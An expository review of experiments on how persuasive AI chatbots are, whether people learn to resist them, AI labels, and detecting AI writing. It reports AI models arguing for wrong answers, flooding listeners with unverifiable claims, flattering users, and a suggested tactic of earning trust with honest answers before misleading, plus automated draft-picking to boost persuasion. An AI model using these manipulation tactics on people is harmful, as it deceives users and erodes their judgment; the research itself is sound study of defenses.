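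Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, looked for this kind of learning within a single quiz. They paid 888 people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. One group of 180 worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, who was either another participant or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 AI model from Anthropic. Persuaders were randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

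People who worked alone got 70 percent of the questions right. Claude raised this to 82 percent when it argued for right answers and lowered it to 55 percent when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders had smaller effects, raising the score to 78 percent and lowering it to 62 percent.

Claude's influence weakened as the quiz went on. On the first question, people went along with Claude about 13 percentage points more often than others went along with a human persuader. Claude's influence then fell by about 1 point per question while the human persuaders' influence did not decline, which left Claude about 4 points ahead on the tenth. In a follow-up study, DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model, started about 7 points above the human persuaders from the first study and lost 0.8 points per question.

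The decline was statistically significant only when Claude argued for wrong answers, at 1.58 points per question. When it argued for right answers, the decline was 0.45 points per question, which could be chance. By a rough calculation, people chose Claude's wrong answer about 53 percent of the time on the first question and 39 percent on the last. People working alone got 30 percent wrong, so the errors Claude added fell from about 23 points to 9.

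Quiz takers seem to have told Claude's right answers from its wrong ones rather than distrusting all of them. If they had stopped listening to Claude, they would also have lost the benefit of its right answers, which was 12 points, nearly as large as the 15 points its wrong answers took away. Boredom is unlikely for the same reason. Liu and colleagues found that both AI models repeated the same rhetorical patterns more than people did, and they suggest that quiz takers may have come to see the patterns as a tactic. But annoying phrasing should put people off right answers as well as wrong ones.

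Quiz takers seem to have learned from questions they could check against their own knowledge. Liu and colleagues picked out cases in which someone stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Compliance with Claude was 72.6 percent before such an experience and 60.5 percent after it. With human persuaders, the figures were 60.0 and 59.1 percent. People who recognize that Claude is wrong probably know more than average and would follow it less anyway, but that alone should have produced a similar gap with human persuaders. Liu and colleagues had not planned these analyses in advance, so the results need to be replicated.

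### With and without the correct answer

A quiz taker who knows one answer can use it to test the persuader. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examined what people learn when someone else supplies the answer or nobody does.

In the first of four experiments, 123 undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. (The answer is day 9, but day 5 is tempting.) The students then discussed five of their answers with an adviser, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. For each student, the adviser was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. After each conversation the students answered the question again and saw the correct answer.

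The always-wrong adviser soon lost influence. When it disagreed with a student, it changed the student's answer 56 percent of the time in the first conversation and 35 percent in the fourth, after it had been wrong three times. The half-right adviser's rate fell from 77 to 54 percent, while the always-right adviser's rose from 80 to 95 percent. The figures for the always-wrong adviser are imprecise because it disagreed with only about 18 students in each conversation.

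In the fifth conversation, however, the always-wrong adviser succeeded 61 percent of the time, because Jones and colleagues chose this question differently. The first four were questions each student had answered very confidently (91 percent confidence on average), two correctly and two incorrectly, so that the feedback would make a strong impression. The fifth was one the student had been unsure about (21 percent on average), which made any persuasion easier to detect.

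An unsure person may switch answers without any persuasion. Jones and colleagues put the probability of this at

(1 − *c*)/2,

where *c* is the person's confidence in their original answer, from 0 to 1. At a confidence of 0.21 the formula gives about 40 percent, and at 0.91 it gives less than 5 percent. The adviser was therefore about 30 points above chance in the fourth conversation and about 21 points above it in the fifth, so the jump to 61 percent doesn't mean that students had started trusting it again. It does mean that four failures in a row did not stop them from following an adviser when they had no firm answer of their own.

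The students knew that this adviser was often wrong, rating how often it had said incorrect things at 5.6 on a seven-point scale. But they were as inclined to think it had made honest mistakes as to think someone had told it to mislead them. The difference matters outside the laboratory because a manipulative adviser's errors serve the sender instead of occurring at random, as honest mistakes do.

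Jones and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 128 students and no feedback. On the final question, the always-right adviser succeeded 90 percent of the time, the half-right adviser 88 percent and the always-wrong adviser 89 percent. Students rated the always-right adviser as less often mistaken, but this did not affect what they did.

Those two experiments took place at different times, and a final question that students were unsure about made the adviser's job easy. The third experiment, with 420 students, dealt with both problems. Chance decided who received feedback, and the final question was now the one each student had answered most confidently and correctly, with an average confidence of 95 percent. The adviser always argued for the wrong answer. This table gives the share of students who switched to it after a conversation:

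| Adviser's record in the first four conversations | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong every time still talked nearly half of the students out of an answer they were almost sure of. It succeeded more often than the always-right adviser, though chance could explain that difference. With feedback, the always-wrong adviser's success rate fell to 21 percent, which was not clearly above the about 3 percent expected from random switching.

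Feedback also made students easier to mislead in one case. Those who had seen an adviser answer four questions correctly were more likely to follow it on the fifth, where it was wrong for the first time. Trusting it was sensible given its record, but led two thirds of them to give up a correct answer. A sender who wants to mislead people about something important could therefore start by giving honest answers to questions they can check.

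Some students had no conversation and saw only a message stating the adviser's answer. The adviser's record also affected how often they followed it. With feedback, 25 percent followed a wrong hint if the earlier hints had been right, compared with 6 percent if the earlier hints had been wrong. So students may have learned only whether the adviser's answers were worth following, and nothing about how it argues. That knowledge protects people from one source, but it would not help them recognize the same arguments from another.

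### Trust that starts high

For the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 Americans online and had some of them act as advisers. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and the final question came from the same pool of confident answers as the others.

In the first conversation, the AI changed people's answers in 83 percent of disagreements, compared with 50 percent for human advisers. By the last conversation, an AI that had always been right changed people's answers 90 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for one that had been right half the time. Past accuracy made little difference for human advisers, whose rates were 51 and 45 percent.

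People trusted the AI from the start, and their trust changed mainly when feedback exposed its mistakes. A new AI adviser may therefore be most persuasive before anyone knows how reliable it is, as one would expect of a new manipulation tactic.

Liu and colleagues' quiz takers also adjusted to an AI persuader's failures but not to a human's. Perhaps people expect a machine to perform consistently, so they rely more on its past performance to predict what it will do. Or human advisers may get less credit for being right because they explain themselves badly. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, human advisers said something false in 35 percent of the conversations where they defended the correct answer, compared with about 5 percent for the AI.

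People's own knowledge gave them some protection even without feedback. Across the four experiments, when people were 50 percent confident in their original answer, the AI was hardly more persuasive with true answers than with false ones. When they were 90 percent confident, it was about 17 points more persuasive with true answers. This fits the view that people stay vigilant by checking new claims against old beliefs, but such checking leaves them most exposed on the subjects they know least about, which they are likely to ask an AI about.

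GPT-4.5 occasionally admitted that the student was right, which gave the student feedback, and it then almost always failed to persuade. It conceded in 54 percent of the conversations in which it had to defend the wrong answer about the sourdough. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations, so its students did not get this feedback. Jones and colleagues had removed the sourdough question before testing GPT-5, but GPT-4.5 had conceded in 4.6 percent of conversations when defending false answers to the remaining questions.

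### More claims than a listener can check

Political arguments rarely end with someone revealing the correct answer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of its four experiments, participants discussed a British policy proposal with a human or an AI persuader, typically for 14 minutes. They rated their agreement with the proposal from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the change with the change among people who had chatted about something unrelated.

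The AI models, which included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, moved opinions by about 14 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary online workers and 6.9 for professional canvassers. A group of 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points, even though they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could earn large bonuses. When 43 of the debaters returned for eight hours of coaching with the AI that had outperformed them, they did not improve significantly.

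The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised about 15 pence more per person than canvassers from a firm that had collected for the same charity for years.

The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited its replies to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. It normally replied in under a second with about 294 words, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims it made in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

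That doesn't prove that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the restriction also changed length and speed. But when Hackenburg and colleagues put the number of claims and the number of words into the same statistical model, the number of claims predicted persuasion better. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, so false claims seem to have helped too.

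Listeners could not check 37 claims in 14 minutes, and they barely noticed when claims were false. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and the listener's impression that the persuader had "lied or made things up" was 0.05, so inaccuracy accounted for 0.25 percent of the variation in that impression. Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with a feeling of having learned a lot as accurate ones were.

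Overconfident language was not a reliable warning sign either. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, part of Claude's advantage over people seemed to come from words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely". But the AI models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study used fewer such words than the human persuaders and were still more persuasive.

### Fading is different from resistance

In September 2026, five to ten months after the first three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again, and 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to detect. In the donation experiment, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable after about four and a half months.

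An opinion can drift back toward its starting point because people forget the arguments, hear other ones or return to the views of their friends. None of these necessarily makes people harder to persuade next time, so a fall from 12.9 points to 1.9 does not by itself show that they learned to resist. To detect resistance, researchers have to measure the immediate effect of a later conversation. If a second conversation moved the same person another 13 points, that person would have learned no resistance, even if the first effect had worn off completely. The decline in Liu and colleagues' quiz is better evidence of resistance, because every question was new.

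Hackenburg and colleagues let people take part several times, and participants in the first three experiments averaged about four conversations each. The researchers adjusted their estimates for the number of earlier conversations. They found that AI already outperformed human persuaders in people's first session, so its lead did not depend on familiarity. They left open whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect. If someone talked to the same persuasive AI every week, each conversation's effect would have little time to fade before the next one.

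*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) tested conditions closer to everyday use. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four conversations, a week apart, with the same AI on a single subject, either climate change, math anxiety or health misinformation. After each conversation, they rated how firmly they still held their original position and how much the AI had changed their views. Their answers typically moved by only about 10 points on a 100-point scale from one week to the next, and people who began with strong convictions mostly kept them. Those who trusted AI more reported more change.

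This stability is consistent with Mercier's view that people reject what doesn't fit their beliefs, but the study could easily have missed both growing influence and growing resistance. Everyone talked to an AI, so there was no comparison group, and people may judge poorly how much a conversation has changed their minds. According to *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), the AI's instructions were to point out fallacies and keep to the subject, which is milder than an instruction to persuade. The software also offered participants ready-made replies for challenging the AI. Only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four conversations, and those who disliked talking to the AI may have been the first to leave.

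### Does it help to label AI messages?

If people adjust to what they know about an adviser, telling them that a message comes from AI might make them more careful. The European Union's AI Act requires labels on some AI-generated content. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 1,601 Americans. Participants read a message by GPT-4o in favor of a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell a third group who wrote it.

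The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label changed this by only 0.1 points compared with no label, and the 95 percent confidence interval, from −1.7 to 2.0, makes a large effect unlikely. Disbelief can't explain the result, because almost 95 percent of people who saw the AI label believed it. There was some evidence that older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one. The messages relied on evidence and expert opinion, and a label might matter more for a personal story, because its force depends on a person having lived through it.

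Labeling a chatbot as AI does not seem to make it less persuasive. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a conversation raised support for a policy by 13.1 points with an AI label and 12.6 without one, even though 98 percent of the people shown the label remembered it afterward. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) reports that labels make people think content is less accurate but have limited other effects.

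A label of this kind identifies the sender as AI but gives no information about its reliability or purpose. People often already know that the sender is AI. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, 94 percent of those with an AI adviser correctly identified it as AI. The same chatbot study found that disclosing the intent to persuade does reduce persuasion. This agrees with the experiment in which children resisted an advertisement after hearing that it was meant to manipulate them.

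Warnings may work less well against an AI that tells people what they want to hear. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used an AI system that flattered and agreed with them. A plain AI label had no measurable effect. Explicit warnings about the flattery made the system seem less objective, but users still felt just as well understood by it, and the warnings had little effect on whether they accepted its advice. Flattery may also help an AI that disagrees with people. Jones and colleagues found that advisers that flattered the student in their first message were more likely to succeed, though the researchers did not assign flattery at random.

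Even if a label did reduce persuasion, it might not be an improvement, because labels apply to accurate AI messages as well as misleading ones. Claude's right answers raised quiz scores by 12 points, and a general warning about AI would lose some of that benefit. Feedback, by contrast, let quiz takers and students respond to how the adviser had performed.

### Which advice shows its results?

Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly ask AI about things they don't already know, and that the quick, unambiguous feedback in their experiment may be the exception in real life. The closest everyday equivalents are tasks where the user sees the result the same day and few things besides the advice could explain it, such as fixing a computer program, following a recipe or finding the way to a station. Even then, the feedback covers only what the user can see, since a program can run perfectly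 and still contain a security flaw.

The results of financial, dietary and career advice take months or years to appear, and by then other causes have affected them too. Someone who follows an AI's suggestions and doesn't get a job can't tell whether the suggestions were bad or another applicant was better, and may never see enough cases to learn from. An organization that compares the outcomes of thousands of people who used the same AI could find a pattern that none of them could see alone, and then warn other users.

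Questions about history, personal relationships and politics may never get a clear answer. A stranger can still check particular claims, such as an unemployment figure or a quotation, but someone has to see them first. Newspaper readers all saw the same corpse factory story, and its later exposure reached them all. A chatbot can privately make different claims to each person, so if one user discovers that a claim was false, that may not help another user who heard a different one.

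Many people use a single chatbot for all these purposes. If they have checked its recipes and code for months and found them reliable, they have good reason to trust it on cooking and programming. Jones and colleagues' third experiment suggests that they may also follow it when it is wrong, and they may never discover the error if the question is about an election.

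## Whether learning keeps up with changing AI systems

Someone who has learned when to doubt a chatbot may be talking to its replacement a few months later. Anthropic published technical reports for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September, according to the reference list of *IdeaLens* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-generated ideas. By late November the company had moved on to Fable 5.2. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested 72 leading models that 13 developers released between July 2024 and November 2026. That is about one every 12 days, or one every five months for the average developer.

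A model can also change without getting a new name. The March 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o was considerably more persuasive than the August 6, 2024 version.

What people learned about an old chatbot still protects them from a new one that uses the same tactics, though. The interval *T* in the word-of-mouth model is the time between new tactics, which could be much longer than the time between model releases. It could also be shorter, because a sender can give a chatbot new instructions without changing the model.

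### What makes AI more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much various changes to an AI system increase its influence. In their experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of a particular position. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and their ratings moved by about 9 points in the average condition. The table shows how many points each change added.

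| Change | Extra shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Instruction to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 draft replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 draft replies, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size, so the difference must come from the training that OpenAI gave the model after its initial training. That one update added more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computation.

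For the draft-picking method, the researchers trained a second AI model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn the chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the second model chose one. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A sender therefore doesn't have to wait for a leading company's next release to get a more persuasive chatbot.

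Most of the changes that made the AI more persuasive also led it to make more checkable claims, true or false. Each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. When told to rely on information, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions, but the share rated accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims without becoming more persuasive. The falsehoods therefore seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, not the reason the method works.

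This tactic has already outlasted several models. In the later contest with debaters and canvassers, which ran from October 2025 to May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues gave newer models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same kind of instruction in the political conversations, and the number of claims again predicted how persuasive they were. The AI's effect also did not differ meaningfully between the three experiments on political opinions, although the third took place about five months after the first two, so there was no sign that British participants were learning to resist. But the researchers also changed some of the models, and a more persuasive model could have hidden a small gain in resistance. And since the researchers chose the tactic themselves, its continued use doesn't show that political campaigns or swindlers would stick to it.

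Older comparisons between AI and human persuaders had less worrying results. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.09), so on average the two were about equally persuasive. The earliest studies tended to favor the human persuaders, and later ones raised the average to about zero.

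That average is weak evidence about current AI. The search for studies ended in May 2025, and the newest model included was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Seven of the 12 comparisons also used a single written message, but in the experiments on political persuasion, GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message. The meta-analysis also can't show whether newer models persuade better. When Hölbling and colleagues considered the type of model, the subject and the format together, the older GPT-3 family appeared more persuasive than GPT-4. With only 12 data points, that result may well be a fluke, as they warn.

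### Learning to recognize AI writing

To see how fast a learned defense goes out of date, researchers would have to test the same people on one model after another. Studies of whether people can recognize AI writing come closest. People have to learn what AI writing looks like, and that changes when developers retrain their models. But recognizing AI writing is not the same as resisting it. In the labeling experiments, AI messages were just as persuasive when people knew that AI had written them.

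Most people are bad at telling AI-written text from human writing. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), participants rated news items on a scale from certainly machine-written to certainly human. Their ratings hardly differed between items written by humans and items written by six AI models, the most recent of which was GPT-4o. Readers can't reliably identify AI-written short stories either, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026).

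Loth and colleagues also report that accuracy improved over the first 15 to 20 items, which they interpret as learning. Participants could instead have shifted toward answering "machine", which would have raised their accuracy because about 98 percent of the items came from machines. The reported numbers are also hard to reconcile, since 1,054 participants judging at least five items each would have made more than 5,000 judgments, but the paper reports only 2,318.

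People who often use AI for writing are far better at detecting AI text. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025) tested nine people on 60 articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. The four who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57 percent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52 percent of the human ones, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The five who often used AI to write or edit caught 93 percent and wrongly flagged about 4 percent, so they weren't just suspecting everything.

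Nobody had trained these five or told them which answers were right. They had probably trained themselves by using ChatGPT, because anyone who asks it for a draft knows that AI wrote the draft. A copywriter who does this every day sees hundreds of correctly labeled examples a year. By contrast, *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites a study in which deliberate training raised people's accuracy on text by GPT-3, an early model, only to about 55 percent.

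The two groups looked for different things. The inexperienced readers suspected any fancy word or neutral tone, and they expected people to write more grammatically than AI. The experienced ones knew which words AI overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", and that people make more grammatical mistakes. They also noticed formulaic sentences and vaguely optimistic endings.

Russell and colleagues then tested the five experienced readers on articles by a different model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and four did as well as before. The fifth, who had never used Claude and relied heavily on vocabulary, caught 80 percent of the AI articles but mislabeled 30 percent of the human articles as AI. During the study OpenAI released o1-Pro, a model that reasons at length before answering. None of the readers had encountered a model like it, but four of them still caught at least 90 percent of its articles.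 The remaining reader, who had caught all 30 of Claude's articles, caught only 5 of 30 by o1-Pro, and none when the researchers told o1-Pro to write more like a person. This reader had taken informal writing as a sign of a human author.

Four of the five people kept their protection when o1-Pro arrived, a carry-over of 0.8. But with only five people, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.28 to 0.99. All five were also unusually experienced, and people who had only read a list of suspicious words might have lost more of their protection.

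The five readers did better as a group than individually, and their majority vote was wrong about only one article in 300, because when one reader's method failed, the others usually caught the article. The same three researchers studied the subject again in 2026 with Desai's team, but they tested AI models instead of people, so it isn't clear how well experienced readers would recognize the newest models' writing.

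### Cues that go out of date

Some signs of AI writing become less common soon after people start talking about them. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) counted words in about 1.3 million scientific abstracts posted online between 2018 and 2024. Words such as "delve" and "intricate" had become much more common after ChatGPT appeared. In March and April 2024, several papers identified such words as typical of AI, and use of the words began to fall in April. Use of "significant", which is also typical of ChatGPT but looks less suspicious, kept rising.

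Geng and Trotta think that scientists heard about the telltale words and removed them. Other researchers attributed the decline to the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, but Geng and Trotta reply that it began too early for that. The timing supports them on the start of the decline, but either cause could explain the later part. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, found a similar peak around 2024 in the full text of papers from a large computing conference, followed by a decline up to 2026. Both the models and their users changed during that decline.

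In this case the senders learned fastest. A scientist who wanted to hide the use of AI could read the same warnings as a suspicious reviewer. Hiding it was also easy, since a version of GPT-4o used four of the words much less when Geng and Trotta told it to avoid them.

The em dash is a similar case. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) describes how a fairly obscure punctuation mark became an informal sign of AI text. But *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), which compared 12 models from five providers, found that em dash use depends on how each developer trained the model. Llama models used none, while GPT-4.1 produced about seven per 1,000 words in long texts even when told not to use them. A reader who relies on em dashes to spot AI text will miss text from the Llama models and wrongly suspect many careful human writers.

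AI systems have the same trouble with such cues. *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026) found that AI detectors sometimes treated good organization as a sign of a thoughtful human writer and sometimes as a sign of formulaic AI writing.

How well a defense works against new models therefore depends on what the sender would lose by removing the cue it relies on. A swindler can delete "delve" or fix the spelling and lose nothing, but an advance-fee fraud can't earn anything without asking for money. Similarly, AI lost its advantage over human debaters when it had to match their speed and length, which also reduced the number of claims it made. People who learn to be careful whenever a stranger asks for money, or when a chatbot makes claims faster than they can check them, should stay protected through many model changes. The second habit can also make people distrust useful answers,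 since those may contain many facts too.

### How fast a defense would have to spread

In the word-of-mouth model, a defense survives repeated changes of tactic if *rT* > ln(1/*g*), where *r* is the yearly rate at which each protected person passes on the defense. The table gives the smallest *r* at which the defense survives.

| New tactic every | Carry-over 0.95 | Carry-over 0.8 | Carry-over 0.5 |
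|---|---|---|---|
| Month | 0.6 | 2.7 | 8.3 |
| 3 months | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| 6 months | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Year | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

If every new model brought a new tactic, and one developer's models came out every five months, a carry-over of 0.8 would require an *r* of about 0.5, meaning each protected person would have to teach someone every two years. But across the five readers' carry-over range of 0.28 to 0.99, the requirement runs from three times a year to almost never. Nobody has measured *r* for defenses against AI persuasion, so the table can't show whether people will keep up. It does show that the required *r* depends heavily on carry-over. With a new tactic every month, raising carry-over from 0.5 to 0.95 reduces the required *r* from 8.3 to 0.6.

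Survival is also a low standard, since a defense can survive among a small minority. For half the population to be protected at the end of each cycle, *r* must be at least

ln((2 − *g*)/*g*)/*T*.

With a new tactic every three months and a carry-over of 0.8, this comes to 1.6 instead of 0.9.

Forgetting raises every number in the table by the rate at which people forget. A rate of 0.2 a year changes little, but people forgot at a rate of about 12 a year in the first month after reading an inoculation text. That rate would raise the 0.9 to 12.9, and hardly anyone gives that many warnings. This kind of defense would need regular practice or reminders.

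Public warnings help more than word of mouth when tactics change quickly. Suppose *r* is 1, a new tactic arrives every three months, and carry-over is 0.5. Word of mouth alone is too slow, and protection dies out. If a news story or a message from a bank also protects one in five unprotected people at the start of each cycle, protection settles at about 43 percent at the end of each cycle. It would be higher if the warning reached more people. The calculation assumes that someone discovers each new tactic almost at once.

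### Public warnings and AI helpers

Warnings can travel fast enough. The British government's disavowal of the corpse factory story reached New Zealand in a day, employees reported new phishing campaigns within minutes, and many scientists seem to have heard about "delve" within weeks. A company with millions of users could warn them all overnight.

Receivers can also use AI themselves. In May 2026 the literary magazine Granta asked Claude whether AI had written a prizewinning short story, and many people mocked the magazine. The story's author was cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues think the magazine was only a few months too early in asking a model. They gave models without web access a single text and asked whether a person or an AI had written it. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 55 percent across four combinations of human and AI writing and ideas. GPT-5.2, from 2025, reached 75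 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94 percent.

Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97 percent of the texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged only one of 9,687 human texts. The models could also quote suspicious passages and explain what was wrong with them, which might help readers learn. Checking 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27. Retraining therefore improves receivers' tools as well as senders' chatbots, and people who use these tools don't have to memorize new cues every few months.

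Senders can get around such tools without a new model. In a test by the research group Epoch AI, described in The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*, three popular commercial detectors caught nearly all plain AI text but missed up to one in five texts when the AI imitated a particular author. More importantly, detecting that Claude wrote a summary doesn't show whether the summary is honest or fraudulent. A tool that helps people resist manipulation would have to check the claims or point out the tactic, and people would need a reason to trust it more than the chatbot it was checking.

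People also have to think of using what they know. *People remain blissfully ignorant of AI use in everyday messages* (Dolan, 2026) describes research by Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar in which people judged senders harshly if they knew AI had written a message. When nobody told them, they assumed a person had written it and thought well of the sender, much as a busy shopper may know the sales tricks but not think of them.

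### Private conversations and fast testing

A public warning needs an example that other people will recognize. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* studied Amazon reviews in which buyers flag books they suspect AI of writing. It isn't known how many of these suspicions are correct, but all potential buyers see the same text and can judge for themselves. Chatbot conversations have no shared review page. Two people who discuss the same policy with the same chatbot will hear different arguments, and each may think an odd claim was a one-time mistake. They also can't take a majority vote, which made Russell and colleagues' readers so accurate.

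Personalization plays a smaller part in this than people might assume. In the experiments on political persuasion, giving the AI information about the listener added only 0.4 points to its persuasive effect, and no method of personalizing added more than 1 point. Personalized arguments are a problem mainly because they are harder for people to compare, and less because they are hard to resist. But the underlying tactic can be the same in every conversation, so people can still warn each other about it. A friend may have no use for "it told me that unemployment was 9 percent" but can learn from "it gave me thirty figures and I couldn't check any of them".

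Someone has to notice a problem before anyone can warn others about it, and students who never saw the correct answers kept following an adviser that was always wrong. This finding is the best-supported reason for pessimism because it comes from randomized experiments.

Senders can test their messages quickly. Suppose 2 percent of people pay after one version of a message and 3 percent after another. By the usual statistical standards, a sender must test each version on about 3,800 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A sender with a large mailing list could do that in a day. Protecting half the population by word of mouth would take months, even if everyone who learned the defense passed it on every month.

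The draft-picking method could make this automatic. If a sender kept retraining the second model on recent conversations, the model would stop choosing arguments that people had learned to discount, even if the sender didn't know what people had learned. The experiments didn't test this, since the researchers trained the model only once. The method also added only 0.6 points to the commercial models, so fast testing doesn't guarantee large gains.

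Senders need feedback too, and some get it much sooner than others. A swindler knows within days who paid, and a shop knows within minutes who bought, but a political campaign can't see how anyone voted. Hackenburg and colleagues could measure changes of opinion only by paying tens of thousands of people to report their views, and their three experiments took more than five months. Senders therefore have the greatest advantage in learning when they see the result at once and receivers see it late or never, as when a chatbot recommends an investment and its operator earns a commission on the sale.
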